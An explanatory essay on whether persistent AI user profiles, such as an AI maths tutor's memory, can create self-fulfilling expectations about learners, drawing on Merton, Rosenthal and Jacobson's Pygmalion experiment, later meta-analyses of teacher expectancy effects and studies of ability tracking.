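# Whether persistent AI user models create self-fulfilling expectations about their users

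## What a self-fulfilling expectation is, and how a user model could produce one

A self-fulfilling expectation is an initially false belief about a person that leads others to treat them in a way that makes it true. Sociologists and psychologists have studied it mostly between people, especially teachers and pupils. It is now relevant to software too, because many AI assistants and tutors keep a lasting profile of each user and adapt to it. If an early entry in that profile is false, the software's adaptation could in principle make it true.

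A hypothetical learner starts using an AI mathematics tutor and has a bad first week. She has a cold, has forgotten how fractions work, and guesses at several problems to finish the session sooner. The tutor records her as weak at mathematics and gives her easier work from then on. By the end of the year she is well behind others her age, as anyone reading the record would have expected. Tutors of this kind exist. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT feature that sets lessons at the user's level, based on questions that assess skill and on memory of previous chats.

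### Merton's definition

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", where the new behaviour then makes the false idea come true. His main example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. In a smaller example, closer to that of the tutor, a student convinced that he will fail spends more time worrying than studying, and fails.

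An expectation is self-fulfilling only if it is false at first. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been accurate. Similarly, if the learner was weak at mathematics and needed easier work, a low entry in September and a low score in June are no sign that the tutor did anything wrong. Merton also explained that such errors last because the prophet cites what happened as proof that he was right from the beginning. Merton called the result a "reign of error".

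Sometimes there is no settled fact that could make the initial belief false. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) therefore refers to beliefs that are false or arbitrary, and uses a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different, rather than whether the belief was true at the start. This test suits the tutor example because after one week nobody knows how good the learner could become, and "weak at mathematics" is as much a forecast as a description. We can still ask whether the same learner would have ended the year knowing more if the entry had read "average, one bad week".

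Two related cases fall outside the definition. The first is the "suicidal prophecy", which Merton mentions in a footnote. This is a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true, as when a warning of failure frightens a student into working. The second is lock-in, where an early profile continues to determine how a user is treated even though it is wrong or out of date. If a learner catches up at school but her tutor still gives her easy fractions, the profile may waste much of her time, but it has not fulfilled itself, because it is still wrong about her ability.

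### Three reasons a profile and an outcome can agree

Suppose 1,000 learners use the tutor. After the first week it marks 200 of them as weak, and these 200 finish the year 10 points below the rest. The profile has predicted the outcome. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) gives three explanations for a match between what a teacher expects and what a pupil achieves, and all three also apply to the tutor.

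The first is self-fulfilment. The 200 were no worse than the others to begin with, but they learned less because the tutor gave them easier work for a year.

Perceptual bias changes how learners' work is judged without changing what they know. Jussim's example is a teacher who grades identical homework more kindly when it comes from a pupil she overrates. A tutor could do the same if it treated a skipped step as a shortcut from a learner profiled as strong but as a gap in understanding from one profiled as weak. This explanation works only if the grader has access to the profile. Perceptual bias may account for all of the 10 points if they come from the tutor's own rating of progress, but it cannot account for them if they come from an outside exam that a machine marks against a fixed key.

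The match can also come from predictive accuracy, if the 200 really were weaker in September and would have scored lower whatever the tutor had recorded. Or it can have an outside cause. A long illness, for example, might lower a student's scores in the first week and for the rest of the year, without the profile affecting either.

All of these stories produce the same 10-point gap and the same correlation between profile and outcome. More than one could also be true at once. Some of the 200 may have been weak, some may have been misjudged and then held back, and the tutor may have marked all of them a little harshly. The natural way to check a profile is to see how well it predicts, but a profile that causes the results it forecasts will pass that check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) makes this point formally for models that guide treatment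 decisions, where accuracy after a model comes into use does not rule out that its use caused the predicted outcomes.

Terms vary between fields. Psychologists use "expectancy effect" for any change in a person's outcome caused by someone else's expectation, though Jussim notes that the term often also covers biased judgement. Darley and Gross (1983) use "behavioral confirmation effect" for cases where the perceiver's behaviour steers the interaction towards the expected result, and they link these cases to Merton's definition.

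### What a user model contains

A user model, or profile, is the information a system stores or infers about a person and uses to adapt to them. Persistent memory is information about a user that the system keeps from one conversation to the next. Without it, the learner's bad week would not affect how the system responds to her in later conversations.

User models are much older than chatbots. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, classified them by whether they describe one typical user or each individual, whether people state the contents or the system infers them from behaviour, and whether the contents are long-term or short-term. "Level of mathematical sophistication" is one of her examples of a long-term fact. The tutor's entry is thus individual, inferred and long-term. Rich warned that a model that a system infers will consist mostly of guesses, and she wanted each guess to have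 a confidence rating.

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels and could infer a lot about a user from very little evidence. When a new user typed the name John, Grundy classified him as a man and inferred that he had a fairly high tolerance for violence and no interest in romance. Rich attached confidence ratings and reasons to such inferences so that later evidence could displace them. She also noted that human stereotypes tend to survive because people overlook evidence against them. She thought computers would at least have no emotional attachment to their stereotypes, but she left open how far a program's limited view of its users might prevent it from correcting them.

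Current systems distinguish what a user has said from what the system concludes. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that first extracts explicit facts from the user's messages, which is what deployed products usually mean by memory, and then derives conclusions the user never stated. Someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave may not mention her position at work, her relationship with her manager or what her illness is, yet a model can plausibly guess at all three. *EverMemOS* (2026), a memory system for language models, keeps "explicit facts" and "implicit traits" in separate fields of its user profile. Products have also moved from storing notes on request towards building a picture of the user in the background from many conversations, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes for ChatGPT.

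For the learner, "I have a test on Friday" is a stated fact and "weak at mathematics" is an inferred trait. The trait is more likely to start a self-fulfilling expectation because it can be false when the system writes it. Such an entry is often an over-inference, a claim about a user that goes beyond what the user's words support. Stated facts can also be false. A learner who types "I'm hopeless at maths" may be wrong, and Rich remarked that students do not always know what they don't know. If she is wrong and the system stores the sentence as a fact about her ability, rather than as a remark she made on a bad day, the user model will contain the same error.

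### Four links

For the tutor's entry to make itself true and go on looking true, four things have to happen.

1. A profile forms. The tutor turns one bad week into a lasting entry, and the entry is false.
2. The profile changes treatment. The learner gets easier problems, or shorter explanations, or less encouragement to try the hard ones.
3. The person responds. She learns less than she otherwise would have, or puts in less effort.
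4. The record takes the response as confirmation. Her results go into the profile as fresh evidence that she is weak, with nothing to mark them as results of the easier work.

In Biggs's terms, the links from profile to response are the causal sequence, in which someone believes something about another person, acts on it, and thereby makes it true. The last link is his second requirement, that at least some of those involved mistakenly take the result as a sign that the belief was right all along. A program need not believe anything for this to happen, because an entry that sets the difficulty of the next problem plays the same role as a teacher's belief. The mistake about causes can be built into the updating rule, or be made by a parent reading a progress report or by the learner herself.

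All four links have to hold, so the whole chain may have only a modest chance of holding even when each link is likely. If each link held in half of all cases, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in one case out of sixteen. Real links are probably not independent, since a tutor that draws hasty conclusions in the first week may well be slow to revise them later. The figure only illustrates why evidence for one link is weak evidence for the whole chain.

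The first step fails if the tutor forms no lasting judgement of the learner. The tutor might record only "four out of ten on fractions, first week", or the learner might have memory turned off, in which case study mode still works but may be less personal, according to OpenAI. The first step also fails if the judgement is correct. The tutor may still teach her badly, but that would not be a self-fulfilling expectation.

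The second link can fail because an assistant may have a profile without acting on it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes between having an understanding of the user available and acting on it. A tutor could likewise have "weak at mathematics" on file but pick problems from the school syllabus. An expectation can also lead to treatment that counteracts it. Tong and Walther (2015) describe "behavioral disconfirmation", in which people who expect an unfriendly partner compensate by being especially warm, and the partner becomes warmer in return. A tutor would compensate in much the same way if it responded to a low assessment in the profile by teaching more and still setting hard problems.

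The tutor does not control the third link. The learner may have a good teacher at school, or find the easy work dull and look for harder problems elsewhere. The easier work may also be exactly right, filling the gap in fractions and letting her catch up, in which case acting on the low entry will have helped to make it false. Her disagreement with the entry does not reliably break the chain. Biggs distinguishes people who come to accept another's view of them from people who reject it or never learn of it but whose options have changed anyway. He gives the case of a student who disputes the teacher's low opinion and still falls behind because the material is less challenging. Few users read their profiles, so this second route may matter more for software than it does in a classroom.

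Evidence from outside the loop can interrupt the process at the fourth link. If the tutor occasionally sets problems at full difficulty and counts a good result against the old entry, it can correct a mistaken profile. A test in October could still catch the error. By June, after a year of easy work, the learner will test behind, and the entry "weak" will have become true.

### How to measure the effect, and how to prove it

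Studies of expectations use many different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. If learners with a low entry average 67 on an exam, otherwise similar learners average 70, and the SD is 15, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD.

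This is easier to picture as the percentage of the higher-scoring group that scores above the lower group's median, the score of its middle member. With no effect, that figure is 50 percent. Biggs gives 63 percent for a difference of 0.32 SD, and at one full SD the figure is about 84 percent. A weakness of the SD as a unit is that its size depends on who is being compared. The same 3 points are worth 0.3 SD in a selective school where the SD is only 10 points. Studies that follow ordinary classrooms often report a standardised regression coefficient instead, which is the number of SDs the outcome shifts when the expectation shifts by one SD, with other measured factors held constant.

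When researchers can't run an experiment, they usually try to hold other factors constant. As Jussim explains, they record the teacher's expectation early in the year and the pupil's achievement late in the year, then adjust for earlier achievement, background and motivation. The late result cannot have caused the early expectation, and the adjustment removes many rival explanations, but only those involving factors the researchers measured. This method is harder to apply to an AI tutor because its profile of the pupil comes from the same first-week answers that would serve as the measure of earlier achievement. After adjusting for those answers, there may be hardly any variation in the profile left to study.

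Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers choose people at random, give their teachers a particular expectation about them, and compare the results at the end, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did in the first classroom experiment in the 1960s. Because the choice is random, the expectation cannot reflect real ability, so predictive accuracy cannot explain the results. Having the exam marked by someone who has not seen the expectation rules out perceptual bias. Any remaining difference larger than chance would produce is caused by the expectation. To test the tutor this way, researchers would write "weak" or "average" into new learners' profiles at random and give all of them the same exam in June.

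Biggs calls the experimental method the strongest proof available, but he treats its results as a lower bound on what a sincere belief can do, because a teacher who doubts the list of promising pupils will not act on it. Software tutors avoid that problem, since they use an altered entry exactly as they use any other. An ethical problem remains, because few schools would let a researcher label children weak at random. Researchers could instead raise some entries at random, but that measures the effect of a flattering error, which may not be equal and opposite to the effect of a damaging one. Because the researcher creates the false expectations, an experiment can show that a wrong profile is able to fulfil itself, and how strongly, but not how often real profiles are wrong.

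## How much teachers' expectations change what pupils achieve

Teachers, like the AI tutor, judge a learner early on and then decide what the learner will work on. Research on teachers' false expectations began in 1964, when the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson gave teachers in South San Francisco false good news about some of their pupils. Rosenthal and Jacobson first reported the results in a four-page article, *Teachers' Expectancies* (1966). Their book *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) made the experiment famous, and researchers have argued about it ever since.

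### The Pygmalion experiment

The school, which the researchers called Oak School, had three classes in each of its six grades, for pupils working above, at and below the average. In May 1964 the pupils sat the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition". The researchers told teachers that this new test could pick out children about to make an intellectual spurt, or "bloom". It was really an ordinary IQ test that the teachers were unlikely to recognise, with one part on vocabulary and general knowledge and another on reasoning about abstract drawings. Scientific American (1968) reprinted one question for the youngest children, in which they had to cross out the thing that can be eaten.

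In the autumn, each of the 18 teachers received a list of one to nine "bloomers". Rosenthal and Jacobson had chosen these children, about a fifth of the school, using a table of random numbers, and made no other intervention. Eight months later the pupils took the IQ test again.

The bloomers gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the other pupils 8.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about two times in a hundred. Nearly all of the gap came from the two youngest grades.

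| Grade | Number of bloomers | Bloomers' average gain | Other pupils' average gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

In grades 1 and 2, nine of the nineteen bloomers (47 percent) gained at least 20 points, compared with 19 percent of the other pupils.

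The pupils' own teachers had given the second test, so they might have helped the bloomers with it. To check this, Rosenthal and Jacobson had an administrator from outside the school retest three classes without knowing who the bloomers were. She found a similar effect, if anything slightly larger. The bloomers' gains do not seem to have held their classmates back, because the other pupils also tended to gain more in classes where the bloomers gained more.

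### The trouble with the IQ scores

Robert Thorndike, an expert on testing at Columbia University, called the study "so defective" that he regretted its publication. The Shanker Institute's *False Research vs Public Schools* (1971), a column defending teachers against the book's message, repeats two of his most damaging figures. These are average IQs of 31 for one class and 58 for the children entering first grade, both too low for any ordinary school.

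Snow (1969), in *Unfinished Pygmalion*, shows that these figures were reasoning scores from the pretest. The first-graders were still in kindergarten when they took it, and the test probably did not work at that age. Its publisher had no reference scores for IQs below 60, so a score of 31 means very little. One child scored 17 for reasoning at first, then 148, 110 and 112 at later sittings. The school's average total IQ before the experiment was an unremarkable 98.

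These errors affected bloomers and other pupils alike, so they don't by themselves explain why the bloomers gained more. But random errors matter a lot when 19 children produce most of the result. Jussim lists five bloomers with changes such as 17 to 110 and 113 to 211, and reports that the difference between the groups disappears without them. The result therefore depended on a few children with implausible scores. This doesn't prove that the true effect was zero, because removing the biggest gains from only one group would shrink any difference.

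Snow also pointed out that about a fifth of the pupils who took the first test dropped out of the data, and that the results at the other retests looked markedly different from those in the main analysis. The teachers also could not remember the names on their lists and said they had hardly glanced at them. If so, it is hard to see how the lists changed their teaching for eight months.

Rosenthal soon tried to repeat the experiment with Judy Evans at two schools in a small Midwestern town, where the families were better off than at Oak School. A footnote in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* gives the early results, which Evans and Rosenthal published in 1969. The bloomers had no advantage in total IQ. In reasoning, boys named as bloomers gained more than other boys, but girls named as bloomers gained only about 5 points, while other girls gained about 15. At Oak School, the girls had benefited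 instead. The reversal was statistically significant, and Rosenthal and Jacobson had no explanation for it, but a pattern that reverses from one school to the next is more likely to be noise than a real difference in how expectations affect boys and girls. According to the Shanker Institute column, Elyse Fleming and Ralph Anttonen then ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils and concluded that the prophecy did not work as Rosenthal had proposed.

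### Why timing matters

By 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin had collected 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another, done in laboratories and workplaces as well as classrooms. Only about a third of the studies found a self-fulfilling prophecy, so critics considered the effect unreliable. Defenders replied that chance alone would produce such a result only about one time in twenty. Jussim agrees with the defenders that the effect exists. The average effect was a correlation of about 0.30, equivalent to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The review did not settle whether teachers could change a child's IQ.

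In the meta-analysis *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, Raudenbush (1984) combined the results of 18 experiments that gave teachers false, favorable information about ordinary pupils and then measured the pupils' IQ. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than 2 points on the usual IQ scale. Individual results ranged from −0.13 to 0.55 standard deviations, and five of the 18 were statistically significant.

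Raudenbush thought many of these experiments had failed because the teachers never believed the researchers. He therefore looked at how long the teachers had known their pupils before they received the false information. This ranged from no time to 24 weeks and accounted for 59 percent of the variation in results. In a simple average of the figures he lists, the effect was about 0.23 SD in the ten experiments with two weeks of contact or less, and −0.04 SD in the eight with more. In one experiment on teachers who already knew their pupils, 61 percent of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement.

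The 0.23 figure is uncertain. Raudenbush found that larger studies tended to have smaller effects, and when he weighted the experiments by size, the combined test no longer showed any effect of expectations. Some early experiments also found almost no effect. In Fleming and Anttonen's experiment, teachers had known their pupils for only about two weeks, and the effect was 0.05 SD. So even when a teacher who knows nothing about a pupil is misled, the pupil's IQ may not change.

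Raudenbush also tested whether the effects came from examiners who knew which children were supposed to bloom. In one experiment, by Pellegrini and Hicks, the effect was 0.85 SD with informed examiners and 0.19 SD with uninformed ones. Across all the studies, though, whether the examiner knew made no reliable difference.

Teachers' expectations had larger effects in grades 1 and 2 than in grades 3 to 6, and the larger effects returned in grade 7. Jussim attributes the return to grade 7 being the first year of junior high school in many of the studies. On this view, children are most open to influence when they are new to a place, whatever their age.

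A new AI tutor is like a teacher on the first day of term. It has no record of the learner doing well to contradict a first entry of "weak at mathematics". A tutor that had worked with her for five months before a bad week would have plenty of evidence against that entry, if it used it. The early-contact experiments, with their average of 0.23 SD, are therefore the closer comparison for a false entry in a new profile. The comparison is still loose, because prior contact reduced the effect of false information in these experiments by making teachers doubt what a researcher told them. Software that acts on whatever is in the profile would use a false entry regardless of prior contact. A misled teacher also keeps seeing the child every day and can notice the mistake. How far a tutor can do the same depends on its update rate, the weight it gives to new evidence.

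### Ordinary classrooms, where teachers are mostly right

In experiments, researchers deliberately give teachers false information about pupils. In everyday teaching, expectations come mainly from pupils' earlier work and grades, so they are often right. Jussim and Harber reviewed research on both kinds of expectation in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005). They concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do happen in classrooms but their effects are usually small, and that expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they fulfil themselves.

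Jussim reports that in ordinary classrooms, when a teacher expects one SD more of a pupil than the pupil's record justifies, the pupil typically ends the year 0.1 to 0.2 SD higher. Most errors in expectation are smaller than one SD, so most pupils will gain or lose less than that. Jussim attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectation and achievement to accurate expectations, and the rest to self-fulfilling ones. If those proportions held for the 10-point gap between the tutor's "weak" learners and the others, the tutor would have caused roughly 3 of the 10 points. The proportions may well differ for the tutor, because it has far less information after one week of answers than a teacher has from years of school records.

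Teachers can predict pupils' results well. In *Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance relate to socioeconomic and genetic factors*, which used data on several thousand British children, teachers' expectations accounted for 78 percent of the variation in national test results at age 11 and 85 percent at age 14. Figures like these could reflect teachers' influence on pupils as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

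Teachers' expectations predict the grades they give better than they predict scores on standardised tests, probably because of perceptual bias, since teachers mark the coursework but not the tests. Jussim attributes about half of the link between expectations and grades to the accuracy of the expectations, and the rest to bias and self-fulfilment combined. An AI tutor's progress ratings could have the same bias.

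The effects also vary between pupils. According to Jussim, some of the largest self-fulfilling effects recorded are among African-American pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils with a history of low achievement. Estimates for these groups are less certain than the overall average because they are based on fewer pupils. Rigid teachers also produce stronger effects, because they are slow to correct mistaken expectations. Diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" are also a strong source of expectations. Jussim thinks this is because they seem scientific, and he adds that large minorities of pupils receive the wrong label. Parents and teachers might see an AI system's assessment as scientific in the same way.

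### The case for larger effects

Several later studies have reopened the question of how large the effect is. Economists ran some of them, using large sets of school records and methods that do not require deceiving teachers.

Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used records from North Carolina, where teachers rated each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale before seeing the state test results. Some teachers regularly rate pupils higher than similar pupils' scores would justify. Hill and Jones measured each teacher's optimism from pupils in other years, then compared how the same child did under more and less optimistic teachers. When this optimism raised a teacher's rating of a pupil by one level, the pupil's test score rose by about 0.07 SD. The tests are multiple-choice and teachers do not mark them, which rules out biased marking. As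 a further check, they tested the expectations of the teachers pupils would have the following year and found, as expected, no effect on current scores.

The main weakness is that optimistic teachers may be better teachers in other ways. If they also explain things more clearly, the estimated effect of their optimism will include some of the benefit of those explanations. The estimate also concerns the effect of a teacher's general outlook on a whole class, whereas a user profile is about one person. Even taken at face value, 0.07 SD is good evidence that expectations matter, but not that they matter a lot.

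The figures from Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyungmin Kang look much larger. Gershenson and Papageorge describe the work in *The Power of Teacher Expectations* (Education Next, 2018). A national US survey followed roughly 6,000 pupils for ten years from tenth grade, at about age 15. Two of each pupil's teachers had said whether they expected the pupil to finish a four-year college degree. The researchers used disagreements between the two teachers to separate the influence of their expectations from their accuracy, since at least one teacher had to be wrong. A reading teacher who expected a degree raised the pupil's chance of getting one by 18 to 20 percentage points, and a mathematics teacher who did so raised it by 12 to 15 points.

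These numbers compare a teacher who says yes with one who says no. Gershenson and Papageorge give a more realistic case, in which a teacher's confidence in a pupil rises from 70 to 90 percent. That raises the pupil's chance of a degree from 45 to about 48 percent. If finishing college depends on an underlying quality that follows a bell curve, this shift equals about 0.08 SD, which is close to what Hill and Jones found.

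The main problem is that two teachers may disagree about a pupil for a good reason. A reading teacher might see a talent or determination that the mathematics teacher never sees, and that trait, rather than the teacher's expectation, might be why the pupil finishes college. The researchers tried to avoid this by using only the part of a teacher's expectation that they could predict from her general optimism, how attentive she found the pupil and whether the pupil enjoyed her class. This assumes that these factors affect graduation only through the expectation, which is debatable, since pupils who enjoy reading may be more likely to finish college whatever their teacher thinks.

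In the same study, when a white teacher and a black teacher judged the same black pupil, 24 percent of the white teachers expected the pupil to get a degree, compared with 33 percent of the black teachers. Both groups of teachers were too optimistic overall, and the white teachers' expectations of black pupils were closer to the truth. Black pupils lost out because they missed the benefit that white pupils got from being overestimated. A system that overrated some users could therefore widen the gap between them and the rest, even if it recorded nothing false about those who fell behind.

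*Fleeting or Potent* covers 16,176 pupils. It measured teachers' expectations by how much classmates thought a teacher believed in pupils' potential, rather than by asking the teachers. In a second part of the study, schools had randomly assigned teachers to 188 class sections. The measure predicted gains in mathematics up to three years later, with effects comparable to those of family background or the quality of instruction. Random assignment addresses the concern that ambitious teachers get promising classes, but it does not separate belief in pupils from everything else a good teacher does. Pupils may give high ratings to any teacher who teaches them well.

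The largest figures come from *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (2025), in which Rubie-Davies and Hattie argue that averages over all teachers hide the teachers who matter most. Elisha Babad asked teachers to score children's drawings that came with information about the child's ethnicity and social class, and identified as highly biased those whose scores followed the stereotype rather than the drawings' merits. The average difference in outcomes between biased and unbiased teachers was 0.92 SD. Rhona Weinstein compared teachers who treat high and low achievers very differently with teachers who treat them alike, and found a difference of 0.85 SD. Christine Rubie-Davies compared teachers with high and low expectations of their whole class, and found a difference of 0.87 SD.

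These results compare two kinds of teacher, who differed in much more than their expectations. Rubie-Davies's high-expectation teachers spent more time teaching, explained concepts more carefully and managed their classes better. Rubie-Davies and Hattie say that the low-expectation teachers were not effective. Comparing two extreme groups also produces a larger difference than comparing typical teachers. The evidence comes from only three research programmes, one of which belongs to one of the review's authors. The 0.9 SD figure may be a fair estimate of what a pupil gains from having a high-expectation teacher instead of a low-expectation one, but it is far too high as an estimate of the effect of one false belief about one pupil.

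### Whether effects build up or fade

Jussim and Harber judged in 2005 that the effects of teachers' expectations generally do not accumulate from year to year and are more likely to fade. One reason is that pupils change teachers, and a new teacher may not share the previous one's mistaken expectation. If the effects did accumulate, even a small one could matter a great deal, since a pupil who lost 0.15 SD a year would be more than one SD behind after eight years.

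Hill and Jones found no sign that the gains from an optimistic teacher lasted into later years, except among the small number of pupils who had the same teacher two years running. For those pupils, high expectations in the first year had an even larger effect on scores in the second. Schools do not keep teachers and pupils together at random, so this result calls for caution. It is still directly relevant to persistent memory, because a profile that carries over from year to year removes the fresh start that a new teacher gives. A learner who uses the same AI tutor throughout her schooling is more like the pupils who kept their teacher than those who changed.

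Other evidence suggests that the effects last longer. Nicole Sorhagen reported in 2013 that first-grade teachers' misjudgements of their pupils predicted the pupils' test scores at age 15. The college study found effects years after tenth grade, and *Fleeting or Potent* found them three years later. In all three studies, a longer gap between the expectation and the result leaves more chances for something unmeasured to have caused both. A teacher who "overrates" a six-year-old may have seen a real strength that the tests missed, and that strength would still be there at 15. But an effect on college completion need not build up over time, because a teacher only has to influence one decision, such as whether to apply.

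A randomised trial in Pakistan gives cleaner evidence on how long the effects last, though it tests a lighter form of influence. *Personalized Teacher Attention and Student Achievement*, by Asim, Jain and Khandelwal, reports on 1,537 pupils in 288 classrooms. Some pupils received a private message on their teacher's behalf, with their last mathematics result and the score the teacher expected them to reach. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.21 SD relative to pupils who received no message. Twelve to eighteen months after the trial began, when the messages had stopped, the average effect had disappeared. The gains lasted only for pupils whose teachers had set targets far above their earlier scores.

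### How an expectation reaches the pupil

A teacher's expectations can affect pupils only through what the teacher does. Rosenthal proposed four channels in 1973, which Hill and Jones summarise. A teacher may be warmer towards pupils who seem promising, and may give them feedback about their work while other pupils hear more about their behaviour. The teacher may also give promising pupils more attention and harder material, and more chances to answer and succeed. A 1985 meta-analysis by Monica Harris and Rosenthal found that all four were correlated with both teachers' expectations and pupils' achievement. The correlations were strongest for warmth and the material taught.

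The effect of the material is the easiest of these to understand, since pupils do not learn what nobody teaches them. Weinstein found that teachers who separated high and low achievers gave them very different curricula, and Rubie-Davies's low-expectation teachers thought low achievers needed repetitive practice. Warmth and chances to respond work less directly, by changing how hard a pupil tries. In *Fleeting or Potent*, part of the effect came from pupils being less likely to dismiss school as unimportant, which fits this account. But much of the research based on observing teachers is more than 40 years old, and Rubie-Davies and Hattie say it badly needs updating.

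Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, tested whether teachers give different feedback to pupils they misjudge, and whether that difference affects the pupils' results. They studied 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms and worked out which pupils their teachers had overrated or underrated, given the pupils' achievement, general ability and motivation. These errors predicted achievement at the end of the year. The researchers also filmed lessons in 19 of the classrooms and rated three features of the teachers' feedback. Teachers gave different feedback to pupils they had misjudged, but this explained little of the effect on achievement.

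If the effect was real, most of it must therefore have come through something else, perhaps the material, the warmth or some part of the feedback that the ratings missed. The pupils may instead have differed in some way that the researchers had not measured, in which case the teachers' expectations would have had no effect.

Asim and colleagues isolated a different route, the pupils' own reaction to a message. Teachers did not know which pupils had received messages, so they had no reason to treat those pupils differently in class. Pupils who received only their past result improved by 0.18 SD, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.21 SD gain among pupils who also received a target. Pupils took both messages as a sign that the teacher was paying attention to them, so much of the apparent effect of expectations may come from feeling noticed. However, more ambitious targets did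 produce larger gains.

### How large the effect is likely to be

The evidence best supports an estimate that a teacher's false expectation about a pupil changes that pupil's achievement by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD) over a school year. At 0.2 SD, 58 percent of pupils whose teachers expected more of them would score above the median of the others. That gain would be worth having across a school system, but a teacher would struggle to see it in a single classroom.

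The size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. A 1980 review by Mary Lee Smith, which Raudenbush cites, found an average of 0.38 SD across 78 estimates for school achievement and 0.16 SD across 22 estimates for IQ. The argument over Pygmalion was about IQ, which is hard to change by any means and was therefore the outcome least likely to show much effect. An AI tutor's profile of a pupil would affect achievement in the subjects the tutor teaches. If teachers are a guide, 0.38 SD is a reasonable upper figure for the effect of a false entry that arrives early and that the tutor fully acts on. Hattie's own average from nine meta-analyses is higher, at 0.58 SD. Estimates of the effect in the original Pygmalion experiment also differ, with Raudenbush putting it at 0.21 SD and Rubie-Davies and Hattie at 0.35.

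The evidence is weakest for false low expectations, the error the tutor made. Rosenthal and Jacobson gave teachers only favourable information about pupils, and so did the experiments that Raudenbush combined. Jussim thinks high expectations help pupils more than low ones harm them, though early researchers assumed the opposite. In the German study, pupils whose teachers overrated them did better in both reading and mathematics, while pupils whose teachers underrated them did worse only in reading. Babad's biased teachers, by contrast, had large negative effects on their pupils. If Jussim is right, a learner whose tutor wrongly records her as weak at mathematics will probably lose less than she would have gained from an equal error in her favour.

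## What ability tracking shows about early placement

A teacher who underrates a pupil can still give her harder work later. But if the school puts the pupil in a lower class because of that judgement, the placement determines her lessons and classmates, and perhaps which exams she can take and which courses she can enter later. Even a new teacher who thinks highly of her will teach her the lower class's material.

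Tracking means placing pupils in separate classes, courses or schools by judged ability. Studies of tracking help show what happens when an early judgement controls what a person gets to learn, and how often people recover from a wrong one. They are poor evidence on the size of the expectancy effect, because a pupil in a lower track also gets different material, classmates and often teachers, and researchers can rarely separate these influences.

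### Groups, classes and schools

The mildest form of tracking is grouping within a class, where a teacher splits pupils into small groups for reading or mathematics and can rearrange them at any time. Many schools go further and teach pupils of the same age in separate high, middle and low classes, for one subject or for all. Some countries send pupils to different schools, with different curricula and qualifications, from as early as age 10.

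*What One Hundred Years of Research Says About the Effects of Ability* (Steenbergen-Hu, Makel and Olszewski-Kubilius, 2016) combined 13 earlier meta-analyses of ability grouping, covering 172 separate studies. Grouping within a class raised achievement by about 0.25 SD, and low achievers gained as much as high achievers. Placing pupils of the same age in separate classes by ability made almost no difference (0.04 to 0.06 SD). Some schools grouped pupils from several grades for a single subject, so that a strong eight-year-old reader might learn alongside an average ten-year-old. This raised achievement by 0.26 SD.

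These averages come from old and uneven research. The newest study dates from 1994, and Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues rated none of the 13 meta-analyses as high quality. The largest meta-analysis on grouping within a class compared pupils who learned in small groups with pupils who did not, so some of the gain may come from small groups rather than from matching by ability. The review also left out permanent placements that restrict pupils' later education or careers, which are the kind of tracking most likely to do lasting harm.

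### A trial in which both halves gained

*Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2010) reports the best experiment on separating classes by ability. It covered 121 primary schools in western Kenya that each had one first-grade class and received money in 2005 to hire a second teacher. Every school split its class into two sections. Sixty schools, chosen at random, put the half with higher exam scores in one section and the half with lower scores in the other. The remaining 61 assigned children to sections at random.

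After 18 months, pupils in tracked schools scored 0.14 SD higher than pupils in untracked schools, or 0.18 SD higher after adjustment for earlier scores and other characteristics. With the adjustment, the upper half gained 0.19 SD and the lower half 0.16 SD. A year after the programme ended, when nearly all pupils were back in mixed-ability classes, the tracked schools were still 0.16 SD ahead. The margin of error on the unadjusted 18-month result just includes zero, but the adjusted result and the follow-up suggest a real gain.

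The lower half gained even though these children had lost their strongest classmates. In the untracked schools, where some sections were stronger than others by chance, pupils generally did better with stronger classmates. Duflo and colleagues conclude that teaching closer to the children's level more than made up for the loss. Kenyan teachers usually have reason to teach to the top of the class, since officials judge them, if at all, by a national exam at the end of eighth grade, and many weaker pupils drop out before then. A teacher who has only the lower half has to aim lower. The researchers did not observe the level of the lessons directly, but the lower half gained most in basic skills and the upper half in more advanced ones, as we would expect if lessons were better matched to each group.

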